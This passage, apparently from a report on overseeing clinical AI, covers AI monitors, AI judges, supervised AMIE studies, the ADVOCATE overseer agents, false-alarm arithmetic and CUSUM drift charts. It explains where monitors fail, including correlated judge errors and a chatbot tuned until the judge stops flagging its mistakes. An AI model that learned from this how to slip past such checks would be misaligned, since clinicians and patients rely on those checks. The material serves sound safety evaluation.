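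The monitor improves the product's positive answers more when bleeds are rarer. The team recalculated its results for populations in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. When the product reported a bleed, reviewing the low-confidence cases improved its accuracy by 4.7%, 11% and 38% respectively, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of scans. The last gain is so large because, when bleeds are that rare, more than half of the product's positive answers are wrong before review.

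The results were weaker when the product reported no bleed. The published percentages imply that if 50 of 1,000 scans (5%) showed a bleed, the product would miss about 20 of them. The monitor would flag about four of those 20, along with 14 scans that the product had read correctly. If 30% of the scans showed a bleed, the product would miss about 120, and the monitor would flag about 23 of those, along with 11 scans that the product had read correctly.

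Fang and colleagues conclude that at 5% the false alarms outweigh the benefit. I expect many radiologists would disagree, since a second look at 14 normal scans takes perhaps an hour and a missed brain bleed can kill. But the benefit may be smaller than finding four bleeds. The calculation assumes that the radiologist who reviews a flagged scan is always right, and it compares the result with the product working alone. In practice, a radiologist reads every scan and would find some of those bleeds without a flag.

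A hospital that wants to use these figures should first measure how often bleeds appear on its own scans. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* associates the better results for negative answers with emergency departments. The paper's own figures conflict with this, because bleeds appeared on 6.5% of emergency scans and 35% of in-patient scans at the institution.

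The monitor may also not be independent of the product it checks. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows whether the commercial product was trained on the same public scans as the submodels. If it was, they would be more likely to make the same mistakes. The team got similar results with an open-source detector that it trained on separate scans, which is reassuring. Stanford HAI reports that performance differed by sex, age and race, probably in part because some groups had too few training scans. Each new use also needs its own labelled scans. In the bleed study, the benefit of more scans began to level off at about 10,000, and four or five submodels were enough.

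### A second AI as judge

Submodels can vote on a scan because the answer is yes or no, but a message to a patient has no single correct wording. To check text, developers use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues say one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far more than clinicians could review.

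Google's researchers built a check of this kind into a version of AMIE, their experimental chatbot for taking medical histories (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The chatbot could ask questions, but a physician had to approve any diagnosis or treatment suggestion before the chatbot could give it to the patient. A second AI agent screened each reply before the patient saw it. If it detected medical advice, it rewrote the reply, making at most three attempts so that the patient didn't wait too long.

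Of 60 consultations with actors playing patients, 90% contained no such advice. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rule did about as well (91.7%), and physicians did worse (71.7%), perhaps because they are used to telling patients what they think. The chatbot also had its own instructions to avoid advice, so these figures don't show how much the second agent contributed.

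A judge that only grades notes for a monthly report can be wrong without hurting anyone. But once its verdict can block or rewrite a message, or decide which messages a clinician reads, the judge affects what happens to patients. Suppose a message tells a man with chest pain to go to the emergency department, and the judge blocks it because of an unrelated error in his medication list. If a clinician releases the message three hours later, the judge has caused a harmful delay. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore argue that agreement with clinicians is no longer enough evidence. The hospital also has to test whether care is better with the judge in place, using measures that don't come from the judge and limits on harm set in advance.

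A judge's rate of agreement with clinicians can be a badly misleading measure of how well it catches unsafe notes. In a constructed example, a judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes. The judge passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none.

Real judges have shown similar weaknesses. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of a decision-support system for children's care, in which judges given a pass/fail instruction passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, eight judge designs were good at spotting added or altered facts in a clinical note but little better than chance at noticing missing ones. Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't fix this, but checking each fact in the conversation against the note helped somewhat.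 A hospital would want a judge to catch omissions such as a missing warning to return if chest pain recurs.

Adding more judges may not help much, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In the children's study, the judges agreed with each other more than with physicians. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital should therefore retest a judge whenever its instruction or underlying model changes.

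To measure how often a judge is wrong, someone has to review samples of both the outputs it accepts and those it rejects. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 messages a week, releases 900 and blocks 100. A clinician reads 50 of each, chosen at random, without knowing the judge's verdicts. She finds that two of the released messages are unsafe, which suggests about 36 a week, though the sample is so small that the real number could be anywhere from about four to more than 120. She also finds that 20 of the blocked messages are fine, which suggests that patients are waiting for about 40 good messages a week. If she had read messages from only one group, she would have missed the judge's errors in the other.

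Developers who adjust the chatbot until the judge blocks fewer messages may be selecting for errors that the judge overlooks. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Clinicians who had no part in the adjustment should compare the old and new versions on cases that the developers haven't seen.

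The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence is recent and hasn't been peer reviewed (19 of its 66 references are preprints). The paper's recommendations are also untested. Regulators haven't settled the matter either. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how a machine-based supervisor should be evaluated.

### Physicians supervising AMIE

At the end of each consultation in Vedadi and colleagues' study, the chatbot wrote up the case, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician read these alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. This was pre-issuance review, as in Utah, but here it covered a diagnosis.

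The physicians accepted the chatbot's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing it took them about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took physicians in an earlier study. It's less clear that their review improved the decisions. Edits made the diagnosis better in about four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. Other physicians independently rated the results and judged the final decision appropriate in only half of the cases, most often criticizing the editing.

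The physicians also depended on the chatbot's questions. Each scenario came with ten warning symptoms that a good interview should cover, and the chatbot covered 64% of them on average. That was more than the human interviewers covered, but a physician reading the transcript often had to notice that a question was missing. The study used actors, and the workflow was new to everyone. Vedadi and colleagues say that their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

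In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) let the chatbot AMIE talk to real patients while a physician watched. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

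One of seven internal medicine physicians followed each conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient became significantly distressed because of the conversation with the AI.
3. The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

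Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read every transcript and check that the supervision was working, then resumed without changing anything.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which is encouraging but still consistent with a true stoppage rate of about 3%. The researchers switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations because replies had become slow, so each version had only about 50 patients. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and participants had to speak English and use a computer.

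The supervisors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A hospital that counted only how often supervisors stopped the AI would miss these interventions, even though the advice about emergency care may have mattered a great deal to that patient.

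The study also shows the limits of screening patients by their charts. Two more patients had a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that should have excluded them, but it emerged only during the chat. No check of their charts could have caught it, because the reason listed for the visit didn't match what they wanted to talk about.

A later human check can also fail to happen. The doctors who saw the patients received AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand, but in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they hadn't had a chance to look at either. Live supervision needs a physician for every conversation. If each conversation took 20 minutes, a service with 400 a day would need about 133 hours of physicians' time daily. Live supervision is reasonable for a new system's first hundred patients, but it is hard to imagine continuing it for the next hundred thousand.

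### Supervisory agents in the ADVOCATE programme

The US government is paying for an attempt to automate this kind of supervision. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) runs a $62.7 million programme to develop AI agents that manage heart failure between visits. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, these agents should be able to adjust medication on their own, while a separate AI "overseer" monitors them after they enter clinical use.

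ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026. Stanford University will build the overseer in three stages, each needing more computing than the last: a filter for outliers, a set of rules, and an AI agent that investigates a case in depth and explains each finding. Updoc, one of three teams building the patient-facing agents, plans a further check inside its own system, where every action must pass rules written by clinicians before the system carries it out. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The patient-facing teams have 24 months to apply for FDA authorisation.

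Running the checks that need the least computation first makes sense if most decisions are routine. But if only cases flagged by the outlier filter reach the later stages, an ordinary-looking mistake such as the missed pregnancy will never reach the agent that might have investigated it. A random sample of ordinary cases should therefore go through every stage. Having a different team build the overseer is a sensible precaution, but if both teams use the same underlying language model, the overseer may make the same errors it is supposed to catch.

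There are no results yet, so nobody knows how often the overseer will be right. We can still estimate how many false alarms to expect for a given level of accuracy.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good decisions sounds fairly accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
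|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good decisions | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, point to real errors. The reviewer reads about six false alarms for each error caught, and four errors pass without a flag. False alarms dominate because good decisions are far more common than bad ones, so wrongly flagging a small share of the good ones produces more flags than catching most of the errors.

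Here is what happens if one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Flags | Real errors among them | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 16 (14%) | 4 |
| The monitor catches 95% of errors | 117 | 19 (16%) | 1 |
| The monitor wrongly flags 1% of good decisions | 26 | 16 (62%) | 4 |
| The AI system makes a tenth as many errors | 101 | about 2 (2%) | less than 1 |
| A second, equally good monitor checks the flagged cases | 23 | 13 (57%) | 7 |

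The fourth row suggests that better AI alone will not solve the problem. When the system improves and the monitor stays the same, the reviewer has almost as many flags to read, and nearly all of them are false. In the last row, a staged design like the one planned for ADVOCATE removes most of the false alarms but lets three more errors through. Even this assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated.

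The monitor still saves a lot of work. At six minutes a case, a physician would need 100 hours to check all 1,000 decisions and 11.4 hours to check the flagged ones. The renewal service makes 400 decisions a day, so the monitor would flag about 46 of them, which would take about four and a half hours to read. One physician could manage this if the work is scheduled.

But if the service holds every flagged renewal until a physician has read it, about 39 patients a day will wait for a prescription that was fine. A renewal flagged at six on Friday evening could wait until Monday, so patients with the fewest tablets left should go first, as after a system stop. If nobody has read a case by its deadline, the service should send it to the on-call physician rather than release it automatically, because automatic release could let flagged renewals through unread on a busy weekend.

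Holding a decision is the wrong response when delay is the greater danger. A flag on a sepsis alert should appear beside the alert, so that the nurse can go at once and examine the patient more carefully. An insulin pump's monitor has to act alone, for example by limiting the dose.

Alert fatigue also makes the monitor less effective. If, after a month of mostly false alarms, the reviewer mistakenly approves a quarter of the 16 flagged errors, those four take effect along with the four that the monitor missed. The share of errors stopped falls from 80% to 60%, although the software hasn't changed.

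Some false alarms are avoidable. The service can run the monitor silently for a few weeks and count the false alarms before anyone has to read them. It can use a strict threshold for drugs that can do serious harm and a loose one for antihistamines. Each flag should include the reason for it, such as "potassium result is 14 months old". If one rule produces a third of the false alarms and has never detected an error, someone should rewrite it. The service can also add a few invented cases with known errors to the queue each week and see how many the reviewer catches, as long as none can reach a pharmacy.

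None of these measures will reveal the four errors that the monitor didn't flag. A physician who reads 100 of the 886 unflagged decisions has only about a 38% chance of finding any of them. Learning what the monitor misses therefore takes months of sampling, or reports from patients and pharmacists who come across the mistakes later.

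## Finding failures after the fact

Some mistakes look like good decisions on the day a system makes them. A lisinopril renewal for a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant passes every rule, and the first sign of trouble may be a maternity record three months later. To find mistakes like this, a hospital has to keep records of the system's decisions and review many of them together later.

The hospital can learn the true outcome by waiting. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days, nobody can know whether the prediction was right until the patient returns or the 30 days pass.

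Drift also takes time to appear. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three causes in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The patients can change, for example when a hospital starts serving an older district. The condition can become more or less common, as flu does over the year. Or the link between the data and the condition can change, for example if a new guideline leads doctors to treat earlier, so that the same readings indicate a different risk. A model may still be accurate for older patients if it learned from enough of them, but if the link has changed, part of what it learned is now wrong.

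Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a system handles 1,000 patients a month and is right for 95% of them. If its accuracy then falls from 95% to 75% for the 50 patients who speak little English, its overall accuracy falls only to 94%. Few people would investigate a drop that small.

Other errors are too rare for any one clinician to recognise. If one renewal in 5,000 causes a serious reaction, a service that makes 400 renewals a day causes one about every 12 days. A physician who reads 20 renewals a day would see about one every 250 working days, and might well think it was bad luck.

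### Reading a sample of charts

In a chart review, a clinician reads the records of past cases and judges each decision. Radiologists at Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England did this during a monitoring pilot for AI tools that read medical images. They reviewed cases at regular intervals and compared their own interpretations with the AI output, according to *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* by Newton's Tree.

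As when checking an AI judge, reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the system's, and the sample should include cases in which the software found nothing. The number of charts they need to read depends mainly on how rare the error is.

Dolin and colleagues recommend choosing the most informative cases for review, because expert judgements are expensive. Reviewing only the cases that look doubtful finds more errors per hour, but the results are easy to misread. If a reviewer finds ten errors in 50 doubtful cases, the system's overall error rate is probably much lower than 20%. A hospital that wants both a list of errors and an error rate needs to review a random sample as well.

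A chart review also can't reveal a pregnancy that nobody recorded.

### Linking decisions to outcomes

The hospital can find such a pregnancy by linking the log of decisions to later records, including admissions, laboratory results, births and deaths. A search for women whose maternity care began within nine months of a lisinopril renewal would produce a short list for a physician to check. The search requires the same patient identifiers and dates as a look-back. It misses people who get their care elsewhere, so a patient who later goes to a different hospital will look like one who stayed well.

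The usual measures for predictive systems are *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flagged; *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the condition; and *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who do not have it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI. Accuracy measures like these appeared in 27 of them, but few sources explained the choice.

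Predictive values change when a condition becomes more or less common, even if the system works as well as before. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. If 7% of patients have sepsis, about 38% of its alerts are correct. If only 3.5% have sepsis, about 22% are correct. One source in the review proposes dividing the positive predictive value by the share of patients who have the condition. In this example, the result rises from 5.4 to 6.4, so the alert seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed. It's safer to monitor sensitivity alongside the predictive values.

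### Comparing sites

If physicians at one clinic suddenly refuse twice as many renewals as before, the cause is probably local, such as a new laboratory or a new doctor. If refusals rise at every clinic on the same morning, a software update is more likely. But comparing sites won't reveal a fault that every site has had from the start. GP practices that all used SystmOne could have compared their QRISK2 scores for years without finding anything odd.

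Leeds used monitoring software called FAMOS, which lets hospitals compare results without sending patient data off site. The chief executive of Newton's Tree, the company that makes it, reports that clinicians at one site accepted AI output with too little scrutiny, which suggested they needed training. He says the data also showed recurring flaws in the images, so staff could look for the source. He gives no figures for either finding or for any effect on patients. His account shows that a hospital can collect such data, but it isn't evidence that doing so makes care safer.

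A site can also look bad because its patients are older or sicker, or by chance. If a test flags a normal site 5% of the time, and a company applies it to 20 normal sites, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one.

### Control charts and the CUSUM

Suppose a physician reads 50 random renewals a week and usually finds two with errors. This week she finds four. Four or more turn up by chance in about one week in seven, so one such week is no reason to stop the service. But an average of four over the next few months would mean the error rate had doubled.

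In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) adapt a factory method to this problem. They call the ordinary scatter of a working system *common-cause variation*. For example, a model may predict blood pressure to within 5 mmHg 95% of the time, so one larger miss in every 20 predictions is normal. *Special-cause variation* comes from something new, such as a changed guideline. A *control chart* plots a measure over time, with a limit that ordinary scatter should rarely cross.

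A Shewhart chart, the simplest kind, compares each week's error count with a limit. The limit is commonly set three standard deviations above the average, which in this example triggers an alarm at seven or more errors. Even if the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the physician will find seven or more errors in only about one week in ten.

A cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, adds up small excesses from week to week. The method dates from a 1954 paper by Page. The score for week t is

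S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − r)

where x(t) is the number of errors the physician finds that week and S starts at zero. The reference value r usually lies halfway between the normal count and the count that the hospital wants to detect. Here those are two and four, so r is three. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h, which is five in this example. Because the score can't go below zero, a run of good weeks doesn't build up credit that would hide a later decline.

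| Week | Errors in 50 renewals | Errors minus 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | +1 | 5 (alarm) |

No week had close to seven errors, so the Shewhart chart would not have signaled. The CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the problem began. Its score was last at zero in week 5, so someone should look for anything that changed around week 6.

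### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones. For this example, the averages are as follows.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms, if errors stay at 4% | Delay before an alarm, if errors rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 226 weeks (over four years) | 5 weeks |
| 7 | about 1,160 weeks (22 years) | 7 weeks |

At 2,800 renewals a week, an error rate of 8% instead of 4% means 112 extra errors a week. Raising the threshold from five to seven delays the alarm by about two weeks, which allows about 220 more of these errors. That may be acceptable to get fewer interruptions if most of the errors are typing mistakes, but if they are missed pregnancies, the hospital should keep the threshold at five and accept a false alarm every year.

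Small changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 6%, the chart with a threshold of five takes about 15 weeks on average to detect the increase. The physician could shorten that time by reading more renewals.

False alarms also become more frequent as a service adds charts. A service that runs a separate chart for each of 40 drugs, all with a threshold of five, will get a false alarm about every six weeks. Charts for small groups of patients can reveal harm that the average hides, but their main difficulty is that each has less data than the overall chart and adds its own false alarms.

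### The cost of waiting for outcomes

In the renewal example, the physician can count each week's errors in the same week. When a chart tracks patient outcomes, the wait for those outcomes adds to the chart's delay in detecting a failure. If a hospital discharges 100 patients a day and predicts readmission within 30 days, it will have made 3,000 predictions before it has a complete result for the first day's patients. Feng and colleagues also mention deaths and second cancers, which can take far longer to appear.

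An alarm can take months even when the outcome being monitored appears within days. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) tested a CUSUM chart on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model being monitored predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, which usually begin within a day or so. The chart's score started to climb in May 2020, but the alarm came only in late 2020. The researchers list several possible causes, including a change in how anaesthetists gave anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. The chart doesn't show which cause was responsible, so a hospital still needs people to investigate.

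In the same test, a model that the researchers retrained every ten patients triggered no alarm. The chart tracked only whether predicted risks matched actual ones, and retraining kept them matched. It therefore did not reveal that the model was still poor at telling patients who would be sick from those who would not. Given one of each, the model would have ranked them correctly about 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

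One way to shorten the wait is to use an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that stand-ins can be inaccurate and can get worse over time, so somebody has to keep comparing them with the real outcome. Another way is to monitor the model's inputs and output scores, which requires no outcomes. But Andersen and colleagues note that a change in the inputs is a very unreliable guide to whether performance has changed.

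### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitors inputs and scores in this way for Control Tower, a model it introduced in 2018 to find hospital patients who may need palliative care. Faust (2024) describes the monitoring in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. According to *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, a human operator reviews the model's predictions and records an assessment.

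The monitoring team had no definitive record of who needed palliative care. Consultations would be a flawed substitute because the palliative care team sees the scores. A high score can lead to the consultation it predicts, which would make the model look better than it is.

Four people take turns monitoring the model, a month at a time. The model's developer isn't one of them, because the developer's main job in monitoring is to retrain the model when necessary. Every Monday and Thursday, the person on duty spends five to ten minutes on a dashboard that compares the last two weeks of scores with those from the original training data. The dashboard also shows the model's 126 inputs, how often each is missing, and how many predictions the model made each day. It usually makes about 80,000, so a day with none probably means a data feed has broken.

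These checks found a fault that hadn't shown up in any outcome. The number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, seemed to be falling slowly because the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that the model didn't recognise. The team then linked the new code to the old input. Most of the other faults that Faust lists from 2019 to 2023 were in databases, servers and data feeds. For example, a nightly update ran late, and someone restarted a server without telling the team. A hospital can find problems like these without advanced statistics, as long as someone checks for them.

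The dashboard marks an input red if a statistical test finds a change at the 5% level, so about six of the 126 inputs could be red by chance. To deal with this, the team ranks inputs by how much they matter to the model. Checks happen only twice a week, so a fault that starts on Thursday afternoon can last until Monday.

When the team finds a fault, it sends clinical staff a message with one of four colours. Blue means everything is normal, and green means a minor change to the screen. Yellow means the scores may be unreliable, perhaps because they are a day old, and staff should use their discretion. Red means staff should not use the tool until the team has fixed it.

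Mayo now has more than 500 AI models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*, and a dedicated team helps decide how to monitor each one. If every model needed two checks a week, as Control Tower does, the checks would take between 80 and 170 hours a week. An organisation with that many models will probably have to rely mainly on automatic alarms.

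### When a useful system appears to fail

A palliative care score may help its own prediction come true, but a warning that a patient will deteriorate usually has the opposite effect. If staff treat the patient and prevent the deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm to anyone who compares predictions with outcomes.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Staff give extra treatment to those 100 and to 60 others they are worried about for their own reasons. The treatment works three times out of four.

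| | Flagged (100 patients) | Not flagged (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without extra treatment | 40 | 27 |
| Get extra treatment | 100 | 60 |
| Saved from deteriorating by the treatment | 30 | 15 |
| Actually deteriorate | 10 | 12 |

The model's actual positive predictive value is 40%, because 40 of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without intervention. Only ten deteriorations appear in the records, so the hospital calculates 10%. The negative predictive value rises from 97% to nearly 99%, because staff rescued some of the patients the model missed. A useless model whose warnings everyone ignored could also score 10%, and a hospital that looks only at predictions and outcomes can't tell the two models apart.

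A CUSUM makes this worse because it keeps adding up the apparent failures. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a chart that changes after each patient. If the lowest acceptable predictive value is 40%, a flagged patient who doesn't deteriorate adds 0.4 to the score and one who does subtracts 0.6. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If the model appears to be right only 10% of the time, the score rises by an average of 0.3 per flagged patient and will soon cross any sensible threshold. The hospital might then switch off a model that was saving 30 patients in every 1,000.

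### Correcting for the treatment

Extra treatment can change patients' outcomes, so one remedy is to look only at patients who didn't get it. These patients are not typical, because staff treat those at highest risk. Feng and colleagues, in their work on nausea after surgery, show that this approach can still work if the chart compares untreated patients with others who had the same predicted risk, and if one of two assumptions holds.

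One assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same relevant recorded facts, the choice to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. Statisticians call this *conditional exchangeability*. It fails if a nurse picks patients for treatment because they look grey and sweaty, and nobody records how they look.

Under the other assumption, the nurse can influence who gets treated, as long as her influence stays constant. Say the model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients. The nurse reliably picks out the sickest for treatment, and 20% of the rest deteriorate. That 20% underestimates the risk for the whole group, but if it later rises to 30%, something has changed. The assumption fails if staff start relying more on what they see, which they may well do once they suspect the model is getting worse. When the researchers simulated that change at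 the same time as the model's decline, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

Neither assumption helps if staff treat every flagged patient, as they did with all 100 in the table above, because the hospital then has no untreated patients to learn from. In simulations where staff treated nearly everyone above a certain predicted risk, alarms came much later if the model had gone wrong mainly for high-risk patients. Staff who trust a model can therefore miss its decline among high-risk patients, for whom a mistake matters most.

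A more elaborate remedy gives extra weight to under-represented patients. If staff treat 80 of 100 similar patients, each of the 20 untreated ones counts as five. If staff treat 99, the estimate of how these patients do without treatment depends on one person. The method needs conditional exchangeability and *positivity*, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because staff then follow it more closely.

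Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare six ways to build the chart for a model that predicts readmission, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. The chart can follow three measures, and the data can come from ordinary care or from patients the hospital randomly assigns to treatment.

| What the chart follows | What it needs in ordinary care | What it needs with random assignment |
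|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Conditional exchangeability, positivity, and a period beforehand to learn whom staff treat | Positivity, which the random assignment can guarantee |
| Predictive values in chosen groups | The same, plus groups and limits set in advance | Positivity, plus groups and limits set in advance |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Conditional exchangeability, plus groups and a tolerance set in advance | Only the groups and tolerance |

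A predicted risk is too extreme if, for instance, the model gives 80% to patients whose real risk is 60%. In the simulations, charts designed to detect overly extreme predictions were consistently the best of the corrected methods at detecting a decline in the model's performance. Random assignment sped up detection only when the model had become less accurate for the treatment that staff seldom chose. The uncorrected chart was fastest when the model got worse for everyone, but only because treatment had already raised the chart's score, and it was among the slowest in some other situations.

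Feng and colleagues conclude that, for this model, a chart of extreme predictions in ordinary care is a reasonable choice. It is the easiest to set up because it needs neither random assignment nor a learning period. But it depends on conditional exchangeability, which nobody can verify from the data. It is also harder to explain to a hospital board than a figure such as "40% of warnings were right", and an alarm may mean that the model never fitted some small group.

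### Withholding output from some patients

The assumptions matter less if the hospital randomly chooses which patients' predictions staff see. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention this option for cases "when it is deemed ethical". In the example above, if the hospital hides the warnings for ten of the 100 flagged patients, and staff don't notice the danger themselves, four of the ten will deteriorate instead of one. Three more people come to harm, and the hospital gets only a very imprecise estimate from ten cases.

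Withholding a system from some patients to create a comparison group would be hard to justify for a sepsis alert with good evidence that it saves lives. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the system helps, because the patients without it may be no worse off. It is also easier when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. If a hospital has 50 follow-up appointments and 100 patients who could benefit equally, a lottery is arguably as fair as any other way to allocate them, and it also gives the hospital a comparison group.

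As a compromise, the hospital could hide only predictions close to the cut-off for a warning, where clinicians would disagree about treatment anyway. Staff would still examine every patient and could treat anyone who worried them. This protects patients, but the hospital then learns what the warning adds to ordinary care, not what would happen without treatment. An ethics board should approve the plan beforehand, including the level of harm at which the comparison would stop.

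### How common monitoring is

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, citing a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. The review's title refers to "reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices", so the 9% is probably the share of products with a plan in their published documents. Manufacturers may monitor their products without publishing a plan, or publish one and do little monitoring. The figure also doesn't cover hospitals' own monitoring.

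Other counts are consistent with planning being uncommon. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and 16.7% of them reported a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how the manufacturer intends to update the software (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). Only nine of Andersen and colleagues' 39 sources described methods that had been tested or used clinically. A third of the sources were simulations, and another third were opinion papers or narrative reviews.

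Without monitoring, regulators depend on reports of harm. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found such reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, while manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. Other devices may have caused harm that went unreported, because clinicians have to suspect the software before they report it, and slow drift gives them little reason to. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports that did reach the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023 and found a great deal of missing, vague or inaccurate information.

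According to Dolin and colleagues, the FDA's guidelines on software as a medical device encourage manufacturers to keep evaluating their products, including through statistically valid monitoring in real use. But Andersen and colleagues found that the FDA and other public bodies stressed the importance of monitoring while giving little or no guidance on methods. A hospital therefore has to settle the details in its contract with the manufacturer, which should name the outcome to follow, the threshold for an alarm, and the person who must respond.

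## Choosing between real-time and retrospective review

Having a physician approve every renewal before it goes out makes patients wait, while having the physician review them all afterwards lets some mistakes reach patients. Reviewing only a sample saves most of the physician's time but leaves most mistakes undetected. Utah designed its pilots to use all three arrangements in turn, starting with approval of each decision and relaxing the review as results come in.

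### The same 1,000 decisions, reviewed three ways

Suppose a service issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 20 of them are wrong. A physician needs six minutes to read a case. She recognises 15 of the 20 errors, because the other five look correct from the information the system collected. Patients start their new tablets three days after the renewal, so she can prevent harm if she finds the error by then.

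| | Approval of each one | Weekly review of all | 10% monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases read | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Physician time | 100 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Good renewals that wait for a physician | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors found | 15 | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| Errors found before the first tablet | 15 | about 6 | about one every seven months |

The weekly review takes as much physician time as approving every renewal in advance. It spares 980 patients a wait, but the physician finds nine of the 15 errors too late because a renewal can go unreviewed for up to seven days.

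If she reads each day's renewals that evening instead of every Friday, she finds all 15 errors in time. The review still takes 100 hours, and nobody waits for a renewal. For a drug with a three-day reversal window, daily review protects patients almost as well as approval. Approval is slightly safer because cancellations sometimes fail.

Whether retrospective review is soon enough depends heavily on how quickly a wrong decision can cause harm. Even a daily review comes too late for every patient given a wrong insulin dose, but a weekly review is soon enough to catch an unnecessary statin, which might cause side effects after some weeks.

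The monthly sample protects hardly any of the patients whose cases are in it, but it gives a rough estimate of how often the system is wrong. For example, two errors in 100 cases are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

A service can also combine real-time and retrospective review. Suppose half of the 20 errors fall among 150 renewals that the service can identify in advance as risky, such as those for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, and blood pressure drugs for women under 55. Reviewing those 150 before they are issued takes 15 hours and stops seven or eight errors. Reviewing a 10% sample of the other 850 afterwards takes another 8.5 hours. The combination gives about half the protection of reviewing all 1,000 beforehand and takes less than a quarter of the time.

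### A decision procedure

A hospital should make this choice separately for each drug or group of patients, because the same software may renew both antihistamines and anticoagulants.

1. Work out the reversal window, and how long a reviewer needs to find an error and correct it. If the correction reliably fits inside the window, review decisions after they take effect, and set a deadline for doing so.
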